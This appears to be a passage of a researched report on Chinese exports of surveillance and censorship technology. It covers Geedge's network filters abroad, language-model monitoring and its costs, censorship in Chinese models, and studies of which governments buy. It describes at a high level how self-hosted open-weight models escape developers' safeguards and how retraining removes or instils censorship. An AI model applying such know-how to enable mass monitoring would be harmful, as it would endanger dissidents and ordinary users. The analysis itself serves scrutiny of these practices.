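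The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall's censorship* (2025) reports that Geedge sold Kazakhstan TSG, which monitors and filters web traffic and detects attempts to get around the filter. The newspaper found that Geedge supplied Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Myanmar with technology they had lacked before. There is little independent confirmation for Kazakhstan, because Sheffey and colleagues could not find a suitable connection there from which to test.

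### Ethiopia

The date of the Ethiopian project is less clear. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) says operations began around 2021, after war broke out in Tigray. A company timeline in Lantern's index records that in May 2022 Geedge won a project in an unnamed East African country. Both dates may be right if a trial came before the main contract.

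There is better evidence of monitoring than of blocking. Two files with the project's code, E21, contain huge lists of site names that Sheffey and colleagues believe came from taps on a network, and one is dated 20 October 2022. If so, the equipment was recording which sites people in Ethiopia visited by that date. The Globe and Mail names Safaricom's Ethiopian operation as a provider that worked with Geedge. It also found plans to block Psiphon, a free circumvention tool, but these apparently never took effect there. Sheffey and colleagues could not test from Ethiopia either.

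### Pakistan

Pakistan already had a national filter, the Web Monitoring System, which dates from 2018 and used Canadian equipment. According to Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025), officials wanted it to crawl the internet for keywords and block "immoral" content, but the technology was not good enough. Geedge technology replaced the first version in 2023, after the Canadian supplier left, and initially reused some of the old hardware.

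A status document of 8 December 2023, cited in Amnesty's investigation, shows the new system installed at an international gateway in Karachi, two telephone exchanges and a cable landing station, with 650,000 web addresses entered into it. The Pakistan Telecommunication Authority operates the system, which can block sites and VPNs, intercept unencrypted email and insert spyware into unencrypted web traffic. It can also use the national identity database to help record who visited which site from which phone and SIM card.

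The firewall, which Geedge supplied, is easy to confuse with a second system that intercepts calls and messages and tracks phones. The second system can monitor more than four million people at once, but it consists mainly of German and Emirati technology, according to Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025).

Pakistan has the strongest independent measurements of extensive website blocking among Geedge's foreign clients. But they date from after Geedge's system was installed, without an equivalent test of the Canadian system it replaced, so they cannot show how much of the blocking the change of supplier added.

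### Myanmar

The documents on Myanmar are the most detailed. According to Justice For Myanmar, the pilot took place between June and November 2022, more than a year after the military coup. Geedge technicians inspected server rooms, trained staff of the National Cyber Security Center, and demonstrated how to block NordVPN and Proton VPN, limit YouTube and control voice calls on the app Viber.

The project then grew from six telecommunications companies in 2022 to at least 13 by 2024, with equipment in 26 data centres. Diagrams of one site, belonging to the provider Frontiir, show the full path of the traffic. It arrives by optical fibre, and a device copies it and keeps the connection running if other equipment fails. The TSG machines inspect and filter the traffic, and separate servers store the records for analysis. Officials can use the data at two command centres, in Yangon and the capital,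 Naypyidaw. Frontiir denies having the equipment, but InterSecLab and Justice For Myanmar both consider the denial false.

Accounts of the leak put the system's load at 81 million simultaneous connections, which suggests that it was working at national scale. Connections can outnumber Myanmar's roughly 33.4 million internet users because a single phone may hold dozens open while its apps check for messages or load advertisements.

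Geedge gave the junta a list of 55 priority apps to block, including Signal and popular VPNs. Lantern reports that access to Psiphon was "highly limited" from June 2024 to March 2025, based on measurements by OONI, which collects censorship tests from volunteers. Sheffey and colleagues found 27 blocked domains that also appear in a Geedge file listing VPNs for Myanmar. Logs from the operator Mytel, dated November 2024, show connections labeled as the VPN Hotspot Shield that a whitelist rule let through. The system was therefore identifying VPN traffic as it passed through the network, and the operators could make exceptions.

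TSG can also locate a mobile subscriber in real time by linking their internet activity to a phone mast. This could be its most dangerous function in Myanmar, where the junta has arrested people for Facebook posts. As of December 2025, Tong and Cai knew of no direct evidence that anyone had used Geedge's technology to target activists.

### Functions in use, tested and planned

News reports often list all of Geedge's functions together, although some were running in several countries and others existed mainly in research projects. Global Voices, for example, lists attacks that overload websites as one of the system's functions, but Peymann reports in *China's Geedge Networks supplies censorship systems to countries* that Geedge was still working on large-scale attacks. The table gives each function's most advanced status that the evidence supports.

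| Function | Status |
|---|---|
| Blocking VPNs and other circumvention tools | In use in Myanmar; a plan for Psiphon in Ethiopia apparently not carried out |
| Identifying and logging connections by app | In use in Myanmar |
| Blocking websites | Installed in Pakistan and Myanmar, where tests find widespread blocking |
| Locating phones through masts | Supplied to Myanmar; use against activists undocumented |
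| Inserting spyware into unencrypted traffic | Available in Pakistan; use undocumented |
| Mapping a person's contacts from their online activity | Tested in Xinjiang |
| Alerts when a target changes SIM card or enters an area | Tested in Xinjiang |
| Detecting unusual gatherings from phone locations | Tested in Xinjiang |
| Large-scale attacks on websites | In development |
| Reputation scores for individual users | Planned or experimental; no documented foreign use |

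A function can move up this table without a new sale. The Globe and Mail found that features Geedge developed for one client have often reached the others later through software updates. This does not always happen, as the failure to block Psiphon in Ethiopia shows.

### Machine learning and fixed rules

Most of the documented blocking uses fixed rules. A Geedge document from October 2021 about a mobile network in the Chinese city of Quanzhou describes lists of permitted and forbidden domains, and rules against fraudulent apps and gambling sites. Another file in the leak lists NordVPN's servers. Lantern's index includes a rule for Psiphon that blocks more than 1,300 IP addresses. Once written, these rules can run without machine learning.

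Machine learning helps identify traffic that matches no list. According to Lantern, which cites *Wired*'s reporting on the leak, Geedge uses it to judge whether an encrypted connection probably belongs to a VPN, based on the connection's outward features. As with face matching, even a small error rate produces many mistakes at national scale. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of Myanmar's 81 million connections and the filter blocked every flagged connection, it would break 81,000 legitimate connections at once, possibly including those of banks and ministries. A safer approach is to use uncertain methods to find suspicious servers, check them, and add only the confirmed ones to a fixed list. Geedge's work on Psiphon roughly follows this pattern. Cyber Narrator collects server addresses, which then go into blocking rules.

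Block lists go out of date quickly because circumvention services keep changing their servers. According to Tong and Cai, Geedge maintains a shared database of VPN and proxy servers found through all its installations, so a server exposed in one country can end up on block lists elsewhere almost immediately. A government with competent engineers could write its own filtering rules, but it would have only its own country's traffic to update them with.

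## Monitoring and censoring speech with language models

A filter on an internet provider's network can detect that someone is using a chat app, but encryption usually hides what they write. The company that runs the app can often read the messages, and anyone can read a public post. A government that could obtain all this text used to have too few people to read it. Language models, AI systems that can read, classify, translate and write text, now read it for very little money.

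### From word lists to language models

The oldest automatic method is to delete or hold any post that contains a word on a banned list. This is fast and cheap, but users soon find euphemisms that are not on the list. In *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) describe a Chinese chatbot that ended a conversation when someone asked it to draw a yellow bear in a red shirt. It did so because the bear is a veiled reference to Xi Jinping, though a sensible list would include none of the words in that description.

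A trained classifier can catch some forbidden posts that contain no banned word. Its developers collect thousands of posts that people have labelled as allowed or forbidden, and the software learns which features go with each label. It catches only posts that resemble those examples, so when a new scandal breaks, someone has to label new posts before the classifier is much use.

A language model has already learned from a vast amount of general text, so an official can describe the target in writing, for instance "posts that mock local officials, including by comparing them to figures from history", and change it by rewriting the description. The model may also have learned enough history to identify the comparison, or be able to detect that lavish praise for a failed policy is sarcastic.

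A dataset of 133,000 pieces of content that leaked in 2025 shows developers in China using models this way. TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* cites examples from it, including a complaint about rural poverty and a plea for help against police who were extorting entrepreneurs. According to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025), the prompts in the dataset instructed the model how to classify and rank such material. The examples and instructions show what the developers wanted to find, but they are poor evidence of how often the model found it.

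People still make many of the hard decisions. Baidu, the Chinese search company, sells a review platform on which AI sorts posts into queues and human reviewers handle satire, coded speech and anything else that depends on context. Their decisions are then used to train the model. Ryan and colleagues examined about 100 advertisements for such jobs from 2025 and found employers asking for "political acumen". One reason is that the party's limits on speech change, and a model's training data doesn't show which names have become sensitive since it was trained.

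### Speech and smaller languages

Speech recognition extends all this to voice messages, videos and phone calls by turning the sound into text, which then goes through the same filters. Transcription errors add to the filters' own errors, since a noisy line or an unfamiliar dialect can garble a key word.

Voice identification determines who is speaking by comparing a voice with stored recordings of known people, much as facial recognition compares a face with stored photographs. The phone number already suggests who is speaking on an ordinary call, so voice identification is most useful when a target borrows someone else's phone or publishes an anonymous recording.

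Languages with few speakers are harder to monitor with language models. Ryan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and most other commercial Chinese models perform poorly in the languages of China's minorities. China has about 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans in a population of 1.4 billion, too few to make better models profitable, so the state is paying for them. A national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing, which the education ministry set up in 2023, develops models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. Its stated aim is a platform that monitors public opinion in text, pictures and video and gives early warning of trouble. Chinese companies were still advertising for reviewers who read Uyghur and Tibetan in 2025, which suggests that software couldn't yet fully replace them.

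Many autocracies would face the same problem. If the Ethiopian government wanted to monitor text in Tigrinya, for example, it could not rely on a commercial model to read it well.

### Fifty million messages a day

Suppose a government wants to read 50 million messages a day, averaging 100 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), for a total of 5 billion tokens. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, has listed its V4 Flash model at $0.14 per million tokens of new input. At that price, reading all the messages would cost $700 a day.

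For each message, the table also assumes 500 tokens of instructions to the model and a five-token label as its answer. DeepSeek charges a much lower rate for the instructions because they repeat with every message. The wages are the ¥3,000 to ¥6,000 a month (about $420 to $840) that Ryan and colleagues found most often in advertisements for content reviewers.

| Item | Calculation | Cost per day |
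|---|---|---|
| Reading the messages | 5 billion tokens at $0.14 per million | $700 |
| Repeating the instructions | 25 billion tokens at $0.0028 per million | $70 |
| Writing the labels | 250 million tokens at $0.28 per million | $70 |
| Human readers instead | 50,000 people, each reading 1,000 messages a day | $700,000 to $1.4 million |

The model is roughly a thousand times cheaper, and its cost may be lower still. Doubleword, another company that hosts V4 Flash, charges $0.05 per million input tokens for work that can wait overnight. At that rate, reading the messages costs $250.

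The most important thing this calculation leaves out is access to the messages. The Chinese government has it because the law obliges companies to police their own users. Tencent's moderation system can check nicknames, group chats and even conversations on workplace platforms. A government whose citizens use WhatsApp or Signal can't get this access by ordering a local company to provide it, because those services encrypt messages so that even the operator can't read them. It is left with public posts, messages on phones that police seize, and groups that their informers join.

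Errors also add to the cost. Suppose the government wants to find 5,000 of the 50 million messages, and the model catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It produces 4,500 correct alerts and about 500,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is right. Checking them all would take around 500 reviewers, and officers would then have to visit the 4,500 people correctly flagged. A censor can avoid most of this work by letting the software hide every flagged post and ignoring complaints. Language models therefore cut the cost of censorship more than the cost of policing, which still needs officers.

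The price also covers only short text. An allusion may make sense only with the rest of the conversation, and including that could multiply the number of tokens by ten. Video costs even more. The model would still cost far less than 50,000 readers, but a government would spend far more on reviewers, engineers and access than on the model.

### What police-linked users asked ChatGPT

Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT and can see what people type into it. Chinese officials and contractors have apparently used ChatGPT for paperwork and code while building monitoring tools that run on other companies' models.

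OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of accounts, probably in China, whose users wrote sales material for a "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". The tool would search X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms for discussion of Chinese politics, especially calls for demonstrations about human rights in China, and pass the results to the Chinese authorities. One user asked ChatGPT to debug code for the tool, which mentioned Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from the American company Meta, more often than any other model. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had run the tool.

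OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes two further proposals. One was a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client, that would search for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. The other would compare transport bookings with police records and warn when "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs were travelling. OpenAI could not confirm that a government body used either.

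The most detailed case is in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). A user with links to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT polish status reports on a campaign against critics in China and abroad. According to one report, 300 operators worked on the campaign in a single province. Another described experiments by teams there with two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. OpenAI matched some of the campaign's hashtags and fake accounts to real online activity, which makes the user more credible in general, but it could not confirm that the teams had tried the Chinese models.

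Users who appeared to work on public security were still asking ChatGPT for basic help in 2026. According to OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), they wanted a concept for a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", analyse their videos and send risk alerts. ChatGPT produced about 500 words of general advice on storing data and nothing on how to collect it. The request suggests that these users did not have a working system.

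These cases are good evidence that Chinese security bodies and their suppliers want to use language models for monitoring, but weaker evidence of which systems they already operate. The sample is also skewed, because OpenAI doesn't see officials who use Chinese chatbots for their paperwork.

### Foreign sales

Some Chinese institutions plan to use language monitoring beyond China's borders. The Minzu University laboratory says one of its purposes is to serve the Belt and Road Initiative, and it collects online material from countries along the route. In a 2022 white paper, the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence described language barriers as an obstacle to "maintaining stability" and analysing public opinion in China and neighbouring countries. Zhang Huaping of the Beijing Institute of Technology, who earlier worked on monitoring for the crackdown in Xinjiang, has listed Burmese,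 Hindi and Indonesian among the languages such systems could analyse.

But Ryan and colleagues, who collected these statements, name no foreign government that has bought such a system. The plans are mostly for Chinese institutions to monitor people abroad, as the Qianyue tool was meant to do. If police in China read what Uyghurs in Kazakhstan post, those Uyghurs and their relatives may be in danger, but the Kazakh government gains no new power over its own citizens. The evidence for exports is much weaker here than for cameras or Geedge's filters, where contracts and leaked files identify the buyers.

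A sale of monitoring or censorship software could be hard to spot. Baidu already offers its moderation platform as software that clients install on their own servers, and a supplier could add text analysis to a command centre under an existing contract.

### Censored answers in Chinese models

Language models made in China have spread abroad, and some Chinese censorship is built into them. Under a national standard, developers in China are expected to test each model on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse and fewer than 5% of the harmless ones.

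Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four Chinese and five American, and repeated each question in 100 separate conversations. Many concerned dissidents, protests and other subjects that the Chinese government had censored before. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

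Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One answer from a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models.

Pan and Xu's results suggest that Chinese models are deliberately restricted. Censorship has removed much of the discussion of sensitive subjects from the Chinese text the models learn from, so the study also asked its questions in English. Refusals were less common in English, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. That gap was also smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. The study can't prove that regulation caused the gap, and most of the models date from 2023.

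The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measures how often models agree with misleading Chinese Communist Party claims, not how often they refuse to answer. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these claims as American models did. The rates were low in absolute terms. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with 5% of the claims in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

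CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a larger set of questions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports a rate of about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very low rates in Spanish and Arabic. The people most exposed are therefore those who use these models in Chinese, including emigrants. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots, tested in Chinese from accounts set to New York, all kept to Beijing's official narratives.

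Ryan and colleagues showed six versions of Chinese models and two American ones images on 12 sensitive topics, such as the Tiananmen Square protests, and asked for the likely context and meaning. Alibaba's Qwen3 VL showed the strongest signs of censorship. Chinese models also refused to answer when the researchers reached them through American servers, so at least some of the censorship is in the models rather than in a filter around them.

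Western models also have this problem. Researchers cited in Fortune (2026) asked American models the same political questions in both languages. Claude Sonnet's Chinese answer was more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions 68.8% of the time. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found such bias in every model it covered, which is consistent with the idea that censored Chinese text affects any model trained on it.

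A model that is evasive about Tiananmen is of little use to an autocrat like President Biya of Cameroon, who needs one that is evasive about Cameroon. There are hints that Chinese restrictions might sometimes help him anyway. The test questions that accompany the Chinese standard list "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values, and a model that refused to answer it would suit any ruler. An article from the think tank CEPA, reposted by StopFake, also reports that when researchers prompted Qwen to reveal its reasoning, it produced an instruction to avoid "any political or sensitive topics" on Kenya and Belgium. Models sometimes invent such instructions, so this is weak evidence. CAISI's counts of party claims would miss this sort of restriction. A better test would include questions in Swahili about strikes and elections in Kenya.

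### What retraining removes

Anyone who downloads a model avoids the filters on the developer's website or app. But CEIAS, a research institute that reviewed earlier tests, cites a study that found censorship even in copies of DeepSeek-R1 running locally. To remove this censorship, a user has to train the model further, for instance on sensitive questions paired with full answers. This should work well against refusals, because the model may already contain the answers it was trained not to give. If the facts were missing from the original training text, the user has to supply them.

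A company can also use a Chinese model to train another one. CTGT, an American company, trained a smaller model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts, one in each pair about China and one not. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new one answered that the evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT tested only one pair of models, designed its own for financial work, and sells custom models. Its result shows that a model trained on a censored model's output need not inherit the censorship, but CTGT did not remove the censorship from DeepSeek's model.

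Retraining can also add censorship. In the research Fortune describes, a model's answers described China as an autocracy until the researchers trained it on 64,000 examples of text scripted by the Chinese state. Its answers then described China as democratic. A ministry of information could probably assemble that many examples about its own president from a few years of speeches and newspaper columns.

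### Monitoring without a Chinese contract

Retraining also weakens any safeguard against abuse. ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and OpenAI banned the user. The developer of an open-weight model can't ban someone who already has a copy. NIST warns in its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 that people who host such models themselves can bypass the safeguards.

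A government that wants to monitor public posts can therefore download a model, install it on its own servers, write instructions that describe what to flag, connect a feed of posts and have staff check the alerts. It needs some graphics processors and a few competent engineers, but no contract, loan or visit from a Chinese company. Its data can also stay in the country, which matters to a security service that doesn't want to share its citizens' messages with Beijing. The Qianyue code uses Llama, so the model doesn't have to be Chinese either.

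In the formula (1 − *p*) × *E*, *p* is the chance of getting equivalent software without a Chinese seller. For this kind of tool, it is probably close to 1, at least in widely spoken languages. A Chinese supplier could still save a government time by connecting the model to its platforms and training its reviewers. But much of what China's censors have learned would not apply in other countries. Unlike Geedge's shared list of VPN servers, 133,000 examples of content the Chinese Communist Party objects to would be little help to the police in Kampala, who need to interpret Ugandan speech, including jokes.

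## Which governments buy Chinese surveillance technology, and why

A government can download a language model without dealing with a seller, but it needs a contract to get street cameras and a command centre. The best evidence on which governments sign such contracts comes from Beraja, Kao and two other economists, who found that Chinese sales of surveillance AI go disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies. Kao lists the 2025 version as a working paper that the *American Economic Review* has invited them to resubmit.

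### Counting the deals

The economists started with the bibliography of Steven Feldstein's 2019 report on AI surveillance for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Software collected the text behind 1,300 citations and picked out the seller, the buyer and the year, and at least one research assistant checked each result. Only 313 of the citations described an actual deal.

They then searched the websites and press coverage of every company in the report, which added 15,351 sources. Because a report on surveillance states might concentrate on notorious companies, they repeated the search for 2,878 surveillance AI companies listed in a financial database. To see how many deals the software missed, they read all 206 sources about Google that it had rejected and found two deals.

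The final collection has 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136. China was the largest seller, but it made only 250 of the deals, or 15%. The United States made 215.

The table shows the average number of deals per buying country among the world's 100 largest economies. The last two rows give the totals with and without China and the United States.

| Seller | Autocracies and weak democracies (52 countries) | Mature democracies (48 countries) |
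|---|---|---|
| China | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| United States | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| All other countries | 5.5 | 14.2 |
| Total | 8.5 | 18.2 |

Mature democracies made more than twice as many deals to buy surveillance AI as autocracies and weak democracies did. But autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy from Chinese companies, which made about 26% of the sales to them and only 9% of the sales to mature democracies.

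The gap in China's row, 2.2 against 1.6, is small, and countries within each group differ so much that it could easily have arisen by chance. It looks more important after accounting for the size of the buyers' economies, because the typical mature democracy in the sample has an economy about three times as large. Larger economies buy more of nearly everything, and American sales follow that pattern while Chinese sales do not.

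### Comparing surveillance AI with other advanced products

A long list of Chinese camera deals might only reflect China's large exports overall or a tendency to trade more with autocracies in general. To account for both possibilities, Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance AI with 16 groups of products related to other advanced technologies, such as robotics and genomics.

Their test of China's tilt towards autocracies can be written as

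*trade* = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × *autocracy* + *β*₂ × *AI* + *β*₃ × (*autocracy* × *AI*) + controls + error.

Each observation pairs one product with one country that could buy it. *Trade* is 1 if China sold the product to that country and 0 otherwise. *Autocracy* is 1 if the country is an autocracy or a weak democracy, and *AI* is 1 if the product is surveillance AI. The controls include the country's distance from China and the size of its economy.

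The coefficient *β*₁ is the gap between the two kinds of buyer in purchases of the other advanced products, and *β*₂ is the gap between surveillance AI and those products among mature democracies. The interaction coefficient, *β*₃, matters here because it measures how much more likely autocracies and weak democracies are to buy surveillance AI from China, beyond any general difference in what they buy from China.

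The estimate of *β*₃ is 0.222, with a standard error of 0.103. For the other products, the gap *β*₁ is almost zero, at −0.004. So an autocracy or weak democracy is about 22 percentage points more likely to have bought surveillance AI from China than a mature democracy with a similar economy at a similar distance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 42 points, so the difference probably exists, but it could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate.

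For American exports the same coefficient is −0.015, with a standard error of 0.077, so the United States does not appear to favor or avoid autocracies and weak democracies. In a regression that includes both countries' exports, the Chinese coefficient exceeds the American one by 0.324, with a standard error of 0.103, which is stronger evidence than the Chinese estimate alone. Of the advanced technologies studied, surveillance AI was the only one that China sold disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies.

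American companies' own limits on such sales probably don't explain the whole difference, because the American lean towards mature democracies existed before them. Of the 23 American companies in the data, IBM, Microsoft and Google have announced limits, the first of them in 2018. In deals up to 2017, the American coefficient was already −0.230, a clear lean towards mature democracies. China's was 0.166 in the same period, with a standard error of 0.099, which is too imprecise to rule out chance.

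A similar regression measures China's strength as an exporter. It replaces "the buyer is an autocracy" with "the seller is China" and includes exports from the rest of the world. The interaction is 0.474, with a standard error of 0.030. This means that China's chance of selling surveillance AI to a given country, relative to its chance of selling other advanced products there, is 47 percentage points higher than the average country's. That average is easy to exceed because most countries export no surveillance AI. Compared with the United States alone, China's advantage is 17.2 percentage points.

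### Buying in years of unrest

An autocrat who wants cameras to control protesters should be more likely to buy them when there are protests. Beraja and colleagues tested this with GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports around the world. They compared each country's turbulent years with its quieter ones, adjusting for changes that affected all countries in the same year.

Among autocracies and weak democracies, a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest was associated with a 7.3 to 9.7 percentage point increase in the chance of a surveillance AI deal with China that year (standard errors 4.1 to 4.8 points). The lowest estimate is below the conventional threshold for statistical significance, and the higher ones, which control for each country's own trend, are barely above it.

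The comparisons with other purchases are more convincing than the estimate. Purchases of Chinese surveillance AI did not rise in the years before the unrest, and unrest did not increase purchases of American surveillance AI or of other advanced Chinese products. Mature democracies did not buy more Chinese surveillance AI after unrest. Imports of Chinese weapons did rise with unrest, but Chinese investment in infrastructure and construction did not. That investment should also have risen if Beijing did more business of every kind with governments in trouble.

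Two problems remain with concluding from this that protest leads to purchase. First, data by calendar year cannot establish the order of events, since a contract signed in March and a protest in November fall in the same year. A safe city contract also takes time to negotiate, so unrest may often speed up a purchase that officials had already planned. Second, "unrest" here covers investigations, threats and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and assaults.

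The economists also found that purchases in such years went along with worsening elections, though both could be part of the same crackdown.

### What the deal data leave out

The collection consists almost entirely of announced deals. It includes 250 Chinese deals of all kinds over 14 years, whereas Huawei alone said in its 2018 annual report that its safe city systems served more than 700 cities in over 100 countries. Huawei has a reason to exaggerate, and one deal can cover several cities, but the collection probably still misses many sales.

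American companies may be less willing than Chinese ones to publicize sales to dictators, in which case the data would exaggerate the difference between their customers. Beraja and colleagues cite an American press release about a deal with Kuwait as a counterexample, and their results hardly change when they exclude the United States from the countries they compare with China. This supports the findings about China, but it cannot show how many American sales to autocrats are missing from the data.

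The collection also counts sales to businesses, such as the security equipment that the German company Bosch supplied for the bridge linking Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macau. The economists argue that many business buyers are government subcontractors, which is true of some but surely not all. They therefore repeated the analysis with only "smart city" deals, where governments are the explicit buyers. China's tilt was then 0.243 (standard error 0.106), and the increase in years of unrest was smaller, at 4.0 to 5.6 points. Sales to private businesses do not seem to explain the tilt.

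Deal size is harder to account for, because the economists know the value of only about 5% of deals. A system with 50 cameras therefore usually counts the same as one with 5,000. Among the deals with a known value, the median was $22.5 million for China and $21.5 million for other sellers. These medians suggest that Chinese deals are similar in size to others only if companies that publish their prices are typical.

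The data also end in 2021, so they contain none of the sales of the past five years.

### Why Huawei's sales look different

In Carter and Carter's data, autocracies received more Huawei projects, but this tilt disappears after adjusting for population, income and Chinese aid. Recent coup attempts and natural resources did not predict more projects either.

An obvious reason for the difference is the type of product. Most of the Huawei money went to communications networks, which every government needs. Carter and Carter themselves contrast their finding with the trade in facial recognition.

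Income may be another reason. Beraja and colleagues adjust for the size of a buyer's economy, whereas Carter and Carter adjust for population and income per person separately. India and Britain have economies of broadly similar size, but India's government has much less to spend per citizen. If poor countries are especially likely to choose cheap Chinese cameras, low income could explain some of the apparent preference among autocracies. Beraja and colleagues compared regime type with 167 other characteristics and found that its association with Chinese sales was among the largest, but they examined the characteristics one at a time. Putting income per person and regime type into the same regression would be a better test.

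The two studies also measure different things. The main trade regressions count a country as a buyer if it made even one deal, while the Huawei study uses the value of projects, so one large network can outweigh several camera systems.

Neither adjustment changes how much equipment autocrats have. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, a summary of the Huawei study, Costa Rica is the only one of the top 20 recipients that Freedom House rates as "Free".

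### What the buyers want

Governments that buy these systems usually give crime as the reason. *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (Greitens 2020) examined whether that was plausible. Greitens, a political scientist, led a team that collected cases of Chinese policing and public security platforms from company, government and press reports in four languages. The team counted a platform only if it brought data together for a command centre, so a few Hikvision cameras did not qualify.

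Researchers found Chinese surveillance platforms in at least 80 countries between 2008 and 2019. Countries were more likely to have one if they had high crime rates or were strategically important to China. A country's level of democracy had little relation to whether it had one, and the buyers included France and Germany as well as Laos and Saudi Arabia.

That fits better with the trade study than it first appears to. Greitens looked at whether a country had any Chinese platform, without adjusting for how much its economy would normally buy. Chinese deals in the trade data are also split almost equally between mature democracies and other countries.

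The link with crime rates is better evidence of why governments buy the technology than their officials' statements are. A government that wants to watch the opposition will also say that its cameras are for fighting crime, and Myanmar's is among those that gave this reason. A high murder rate is harder to fake. Huawei's marketing suggests that the company sees several kinds of demand, since it stresses crime in Latin America, extremism in the Middle East and data management in Europe.

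One purchase can serve more than one of these purposes. In later testimony to a US congressional commission, *China, Regime Security, & Authoritarian Collaboration*, Greitens (2025) distinguished governments that want help staying in power from those that genuinely want to reduce violent crime. The distinction is useful, but an autocrat in a violent city may want both and can use the same command centre for each.

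Research on Africa gives more reason to think that buyers take the lead. *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa* (Gagliardone, 2020) examines $6.8 billion in Chinese loans for communications between 2000 and 2016. Only 27 countries received any, and Ethiopia alone took $3.2 billion, almost half. Kenya, Ghana and Nigeria had large Chinese loans for other infrastructure but much smaller ones for communications. The annual total rose and fell as particular governments launched projects, whereas one would expect the loans to spread and grow if Beijing had been pushing a Chinese model of the internet across the continent. Gagliardone concludes that African governments mostly chose communications projects themselves and that Beijing agreed to pay for them.

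Ethiopia had also settled on state control of the internet well before the big Chinese loans. Jili recounts in *The Spread of Chinese Surveillance Tools in Africa* that a group launched in 1995 to bring the internet to the country initially favoured involving private companies and civil society. The ruling party rejected a private provider, and the government then turned down the compromise of a non-profit public provider and took charge itself. In 2006 ZTE agreed to rebuild the national network. When ZTE's work disappointed, the government brought in Huawei for the next stage and split the contract between them. That it played two Chinese companies off against each other suggests it was not a passive recipient of Chinese policy.

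Ethiopia is an extreme case, however, and most of these loans paid for ordinary communications equipment. They show that a government can use Chinese money for its own plans, but the rise in purchases during unrest is more direct evidence of why a police force buys facial recognition.

### Loans, subsidies and diplomacy

Chinese financing is one reason to think that China pushes these sales. Huawei's prices were low, and Jili reports that the state-owned China Development Bank opened a $10 billion credit line for Huawei's customers as early as 2004. Chinese official loans also commonly require the borrower to hire Chinese contractors, so a government that takes such a loan can't use it to buy European cameras.

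The Safe Philippines project shows how such a loan can reduce what a buyer pays upfront. During a visit by Xi Jinping in November 2018, the Philippine government agreed to a system of 12,000 cameras and a national command centre, with Huawei as a partner. Greitens reports a planned cost of 20.31 billion pesos, close to $400 million, of which China's Exim Bank would lend 19.11 billion. The Philippines therefore had to pay only about 6% of the price upfront, or roughly $24 million, for a system that was supposed to cut crime by 15%.

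Ethiopia's deals worked in a similar way. ZTE's 2006 contract came with $1.5 billion of credit, backed by the China Development Bank and repayable over 13 years. When Ethiopia asked for new bids in 2011, it required bidders to bring their own financing, and ZTE and Huawei offered $800 million each. The financing was therefore partly a response to Ethiopian demand, but the requirement favoured companies with state bank backing.

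Diplomacy also seems to matter. In her testimony, Greitens cites her working paper with Edward Goldring, in which the strongest predictor of receiving Chinese surveillance technology is whether a country has a strategic partnership with China, and at what level. Beijing ranks these formal diplomatic ties by closeness. Some agreements explicitly cover political control. In December 2023, China and Vietnam agreed to cooperate to protect "regime security", including against "colour revolutions", a term for popular uprisings that both governments suspect the West of encouraging.

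A partnership needs two willing governments, though, so it does not reflect only what China wants. A ruler who fears an uprising has reasons to seek both closer ties with Beijing and a command centre, even if Beijing never promotes the technology. Sales may also come first and improve relations later. Still, the finding shows that levels of crime and protest alone do not explain which governments buy.

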